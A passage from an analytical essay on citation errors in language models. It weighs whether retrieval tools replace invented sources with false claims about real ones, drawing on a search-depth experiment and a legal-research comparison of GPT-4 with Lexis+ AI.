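It is unknown how often this happens in practice, because none of these studies reports counts of both invented names and false relations before and after the remedy. The experiment on search depth by Onweller and colleagues comes closest, since it measured working links and supported claims separately. It shows that unsupported claims can multiply while the sources remain real. But nearly all the links already worked after two tool calls, so the additional unsupported claims must have been new errors rather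 than replacements for invented sources.

The legal comparison has the opposite gap. GPT-4 without retrieval probably did invent some cases, while Lexis+ AI, which links to real documents, had little opportunity to. The overall rate fell from 43% to 17%, so retrieval can't have turned every invented case into a false relation, but it could have turned some into one. Finding out would require counting the non-existent cases in GPT-4's answers, then comparing the remaining false relations with those in Lexis+ AI's answers. Magesh and colleagues promised to release the answers and labels, so this may not need a new experiment.
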